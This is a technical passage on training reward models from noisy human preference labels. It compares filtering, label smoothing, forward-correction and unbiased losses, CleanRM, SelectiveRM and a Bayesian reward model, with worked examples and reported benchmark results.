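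There is also good evidence that filters mostly catch real mistakes. People who checked the Skywork filter's flips agreed with 92% of them. On HH with no added noise, the collaborative method improved accuracy on the crowd workers' own test labels by 4.3 points. If the filter had mainly removed the crowd's real preferences, accuracy on those labels should have fallen, as it did for the denoised models in *Secrets of RLHF*. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict.

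However, higher accuracy doesn't rule out harm to a minority. When people split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, a reward model that gives each response a single score is most accurate if it prefers the majority's choice. Deleting the minority's labels can therefore raise its accuracy while removing all evidence of the disagreement. Learning a weight for each pair avoids part of this problem, because a hard pair keeps its weight if training on it lowers the loss on the target set. But this doesn't protect a group whose preferences are missing from the target set.

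A developer can test for both kinds of harm before removing anything. If people judge 200 flagged pairs without seeing the original labels, their estimate of the share of wrong labels has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is usually precise enough to choose between keeping, dropping and flipping. The judges should include people from any group whose labels the filter flags unusually often. If they uphold those labels, the labels reflect a difference of opinion, and the developer should keep the pairs.

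## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also leave the dataset unchanged and use a loss that allows for wrong labels, which avoids having to decide which labels to drop. The simplest of these losses model accidental errors as random label reversals that are equally likely on every pair.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but slips reverse 20% of the labels. A label names A when the person prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. If *p* is the true share who prefer A and *e* is the flip rate,

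observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

which comes to 74%. (Here *e* counts only the slips, because *p* already includes disagreement over close responses.) A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels puts a gap of 1.05 between the responses, although the true gap is 2.20.

| True preference | True gap | Observed share, e = 20% | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
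| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Wide gaps shrink the most, because the observed share can never exceed 80%. The better response still gets the larger share as long as *e* is below one half. If the developer compares every response with every other equally often, the flips also move all the average win rates towards 50% by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

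A network gets these averages right only if it pools many labels. A large network with limited data can memorise each label, flipped or not, because the ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap widens in the direction of the label. It then repeats the mistakes on similar new pairs. In this example, a network that scores a new pair like the single most similar training pair will prefer the worse response 26% of the time, compared with 11% if it effectively takes the majority label of five similar pairs.

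### Three losses with a flip rate

The score gap *z* is the reward model's score for the response labelled as preferred minus its score for the other response. The ordinary loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and the loss for the opposite label is ℓ(−z).

Label smoothing mixes the two:

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z)

Label smoothing with an *e* of 20% is the same as replacing a yes-or-no label with a soft label of 0.8. The reward gap on a memorised pair can't grow past 1.39, where σ(z) is 80%. Smoothing doesn't correct for flipped labels, and it shrinks the fitted gap further. If A is preferred in 74% of the labels, the average target is 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26%, or 64%, so the fitted gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

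The flip-rate loss, also known as forward correction, builds the flips into the predicted probability:

−log[(1 − e)σ(z) + eσ(−z)]

The prediction matches the observed 74% when σ(z) is 90%, which restores the gap of 2.20. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to using this loss with an *e* of 5%.

The unbiased loss subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

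[(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let *a* be the ordinary loss on the label the person intended and *b* the loss on the opposite label. If the label is not flipped, the unbiased loss is [(1 − e)a − eb]/(1 − 2e). If it is flipped, the unbiased loss is [(1 − e)b − ea]/(1 − 2e). When we weight these by their probabilities, 1 − e and e, the terms in *b* cancel and the average is *a*. On average, training therefore minimises the same loss as it would with unflipped labels, and the fitted gap is again 2.20.

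Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the smoothed loss equals ℓ(z) + ez and the unbiased loss equals ℓ(z) − ez/(1 − 2e). The extra term in the smoothed loss penalises a gap in the label's favour, while the extra term in the unbiased loss rewards one.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the unbiased loss to DPO, building on earlier work about classification with flipped labels. They report that their version performed better on film-review sentiment and on HH than ordinary DPO and smoothing, which practitioners had already tried. They also object that the flip-rate loss is biased. Its average does differ from the loss on unflipped labels, but with enough data its minimum is still at the correct solution.

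The unbiased loss has the correct average but a higher variance. A flip changes the loss on a label by z/(1 − 2*e*), so when the gap z is 2, the standard deviation is 1.3 at an *e* of 20%, 4.9 at 40% and about 10 at 45%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2*e* keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But this also shrinks the average slope by the same factor, so the signal is no easier to detect.

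For a model with *d* adjustable weights and a fixed set of features, they prove that the error after *n* labels is at most of the order of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2e)

The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², as the effective number of labels implies. The unbiased loss corrects the size of the gaps but can't recover the information lost to the flips.

### When the model contradicts a label

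The losses differ most on labels that strongly disagree with the model's scores. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap up (the slope of the loss) when *e* is 20%. A negative gap means that the model scores the other response higher.

| Gap in the label's favour | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Flip-rate loss | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
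| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The flip-rate loss gives almost no weight to a label when the model's scores favour the other response by 4 points, because the label then has only a 7% chance of being right, based on the model's own prediction. This protects a model that learned the right answer before it could memorise the flipped label. But like a filter, the loss can also entrench a bias the model has already learned.

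The unbiased loss has its largest gradients on these labels. It still works because correct labels also keep widening the gap, with a gradient of 0.35 when the gap is already 4, and over many similar pairs the opposing gradients balance at the true gap. A network that memorises individual labels never reaches that balance. For a single label, the loss falls without limit as the gap widens, so this loss encourages memorisation unless something else, such as early stopping, prevents it.

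Smoothing is milder and has little effect on ordinary data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares Bradley–Terry training with and without smoothing for two 2-billion-parameter models, using 40,000 and 400,000 pairs with no added label flips. Smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 points on held-out pairs from the same source, and by between −3.4 and +2.4 points on RewardBench.

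### Guessing the flip rate wrong

All three losses require a value for *e*. Suppose the true rate is still 20%, so 74% of labels are for A, but the developer assumes a different rate.

| Assumed rate | Gap with smoothing | Gap with the flip-rate or unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | no limit |

A developer who is unsure of the error rate should guess low, because a guess that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which does little harm. If the guess reaches 26%, even a unanimous preference for A couldn't have produced more than 74% agreement, and the corrected gap grows without limit. The correction fails at lower guesses for pairs with clearer preferences. Where the observed share is 79.4%, a guess of 21% is already too high.

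The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for sincere disagreement, so a developer who also counts it as labeling error will set the flip rate too high. This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose nobody mislabels and 10% of people sincerely prefer B. A developer who compares the labels with the majority's choice will find 10% of them "wrong". Using 10% as the flip rate turns the 90% preference for A into 100%, and the reward gap again has no limit.

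The rate to enter in the loss is the error rate on easy pairs, where a wrong answer is almost certainly a slip. Developers can measure it well with test questions that have known answers. If 5% of the answers to 400 such questions are wrong, the standard error is about one percentage point. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the rate, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, keeping the value that does best on held-out data. The held-out labels can be noisy too, because random flips don't change which of two models is more accurate on average.

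### When the flip rate depends on the pair

A single error rate fails when annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of pair than on others. Suppose some pairs differ in fluency and others in accuracy, and careful readers would prefer the better response by 90% to 10% in both kinds. Annotators notice clumsy writing easily and reverse 5% of labels on the fluency pairs, but overlook factual errors and reverse 35% on the accuracy pairs.

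| Difference between the responses | True gap | Observed share | Fitted gap | Gap after correcting for an average rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.20 | 86% | 1.82 | no limit |
| Accuracy | 2.20 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.85 |

A fluent but false response should score the same as an accurate but clumsy one, but the fitted reward model scores the false one 1.3 points higher unless the data contains enough pairs in which one response is more fluent and the other more accurate. Here the flipped labels do change the ranking, and correcting for the average flip rate makes the imbalance worse.

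Estimating the separate rates requires information beyond the noisy labels. If 62% of labels favor one response, the two responses could be close and all the labels correct, or that response could be clearly better and 35% of the labels wrong.

### A flip rate for each response

*CleanRM*, published in October 2026, gets that information from a small set of clean labels. It works with single responses labelled good (1) or bad (0), such as a user's like or dislike, and leaves pairs to future work. Each response has two flip rates, where μ is the chance that a good response gets the label "bad" and ν is the chance that a bad one gets the label "good".

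The method relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another when every possible match has a cost. It has four steps:

1. **Guess the rates.** A small network reads a language model's internal representation of each response and predicts μ and ν.
2. **Undo the flips on average.** The method replaces each noisy label *r* with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). If μ is 10% and ν is 20%, a "good" label becomes 1.14 and a "bad" one −0.29. A truly good response gets the first value 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, which averages to 1.
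3. **Compare with the clean labels.** Optimal transport matches the noisy examples to the clean ones. A match costs more when the texts differ or the labels differ. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total cost, and the first two steps repeat.
4. **Train the reward model** with the unbiased loss, using each response's own two rates.

The proof that this finds the true rates needs strong assumptions. For every response, the two rates must add up to less than 1, and the clean data must contain both good and bad responses that closely resemble that response. If a type of response is always good, there are no similar bad examples from which to estimate how often annotators mistake a bad response for a good one. With only a few thousand clean labels, many kinds of response will also have no close matches.

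The researchers turned the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF into good and bad labels. They set aside 5% of the training data as clean and flipped some of the labels in the rest. Each response's flip rate depended on the prediction of a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The researchers compared *CleanRM* with ordinary training and 20 other denoising methods, eight of which also used the clean labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that a model's predictions explain. TrainRef was the strongest alternative.

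| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| *CleanRM* with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| *CleanRM* with the flip-rate loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain came from using separate rates, which supports the argument against a single rate. Replacing the flip-rate loss with the unbiased loss also helped, even though both have the same minimum with unlimited data. *CleanRM* also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

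R² probably overstates how much denoising improves a reward model. The reported figures imply that only about a tenth of HelpSteer's test labels belong to the rarer class. If every training label has a 20% chance of being flipped, a model that distinguished the two classes perfectly would predict 20% or 80% instead of 0% or 100%. This alone would lower its R² from 1 to about 0.56, though it would rank the responses just as well. Part of each method's gain may therefore come from moving the predictions back towards 0% and 100%, which doesn't matter when the reward model only has to pick the best of several responses.

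Tests on language models are more direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward model and had a DeepSeek model judge its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, the safety score was 0.665 with the ordinary reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with *CleanRM*. The ranking was the same on two other safety tests and for a Llama model. The tests contain only harmful requests, so a language model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

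### Leaving suspicious labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026), uses optimal transport without any clean labels. It matches the noisy labels to the reward model's own predictions, again using a measure of mismatch that depends on both the texts and the labels. It matches only a set share of the labels, because a full matching would force the model to fit every one. The labels that would be the worst matches have no effect on that training step. This in effect filters the data, but SelectiveRM chooses again at every step, so a label left out early can return later.

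The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores, so a wrong label should differ from the labels on similar texts. The paper acknowledges that this can fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern, for example because labellers share a liking for flattery.

The method also needs a value for the share of labels to match, which the researchers set to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. Their experiments confirm that this choice works well when the estimate is right. On HH, where Cleanlab's estimate of 39% is probably too high, the method would ignore many good labels.

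The researchers used the same three datasets as *CleanRM*, also with labels on single responses, and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other denoising methods. With 20% of labels flipped, the results were:

| Training method | R² on HelpSteer | R² on UltraFeedback | R² on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best other method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

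SelectiveRM's lead over the best alternative is small. On HelpSteer, matching every label using the texts reached 0.259. Leaving some labels unmatched without using the texts reached 0.279, so most of the benefit comes from ignoring suspicious labels. In *CleanRM*'s tests, where the flip rate varied by response, SelectiveRM was the best method that used no clean labels.

### Restricting what the reward model can learn

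Another approach makes it harder for the reward model to memorise wrong labels, without modelling the flips. A reward model normally computes its score from thousands of features, which makes memorising easy. The Bayesian model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* restricts features and weights to zero or positive values, and a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. It also learns a probability distribution for each feature and weight instead of a single value. It trains on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model and needs neither a flip rate nor clean labels, but the developer has to set the strength of the penalty.

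The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. With 40% flipped, the Bayesian version improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over ordinary training and did about as well as ordinary training did with only 10% to 20% flipped. It was also better when no labels were deliberately flipped, by 5.4 points on held-out pairs and 8.0 points on RewardBench, so tolerance of flipped labels explains only part of the gain.

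Learning well from little information may explain more of it. With 40% of their labels flipped, 40,000 pairs have an effective sample size of only 1,600. In a separate test without flipped labels, the Bayesian version trained on 1,000 pairs matched the RewardBench performance of ordinary training on 20,000 pairs.

The restrictions also reduced the bias toward longer responses, which no flip-rate correction addresses. On test pairs whose rejected responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

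The benefit for language models is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that training with the Bayesian reward model raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one language model and 6.6 for another. Averaging the individual scores listed in the paper gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and most of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test.

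### Artificial flips and the price of clean labels

| Method | Clean labels needed | Labels used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, flip-rate loss, unbiased loss | None if cross-validation sets the rate, or a few hundred easy test questions | Pairs |
| *CleanRM* | 5% of the training data | Single responses |
| SelectiveRM | None, but it needs an estimate of the noise rate | Single responses |
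| Bayesian model | None | Pairs |

If the training sets for *CleanRM* were the same size as those Cleanlab audited, 5% would be about 1,400 labels for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Fewer labels may be enough, because on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, a fifth of the clean set still gave an R² above 0.47.

The researchers in these experiments got clean labels for free by leaving some labels unflipped, but a developer would have to pay for them. If annotators err 20% of the time, deciding 1,400 labels by a majority vote of five annotators each takes 7,000 judgements, and 5.8% of the labels are still wrong.

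The artificial flips also make the problem easier than it is with real annotators. Uniform flips average out over similar examples. The flips in *CleanRM* vary from response to response, which is more realistic, but their rates come from a trained reward model's predictions. A network that takes similar representations of the same texts as input has a good chance of learning these rates. It may be much worse at learning the errors of an annotator who was tired or didn't know that a claim was false.

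The experiments also treat the original labels as the truth, so a reward model that exactly reproduces the biases in UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings gets a perfect score. Even a perfect correction will preserve any bias that the clean and noisy labels share.

MultiPref records votes from crowd workers and experts separately, so researchers could use it to test the losses on errors people made instead of artificially flipped labels. They could train one reward model per loss, using a single crowd vote for each pair, then measure each model's accuracy on held-out pairs where both experts agree.
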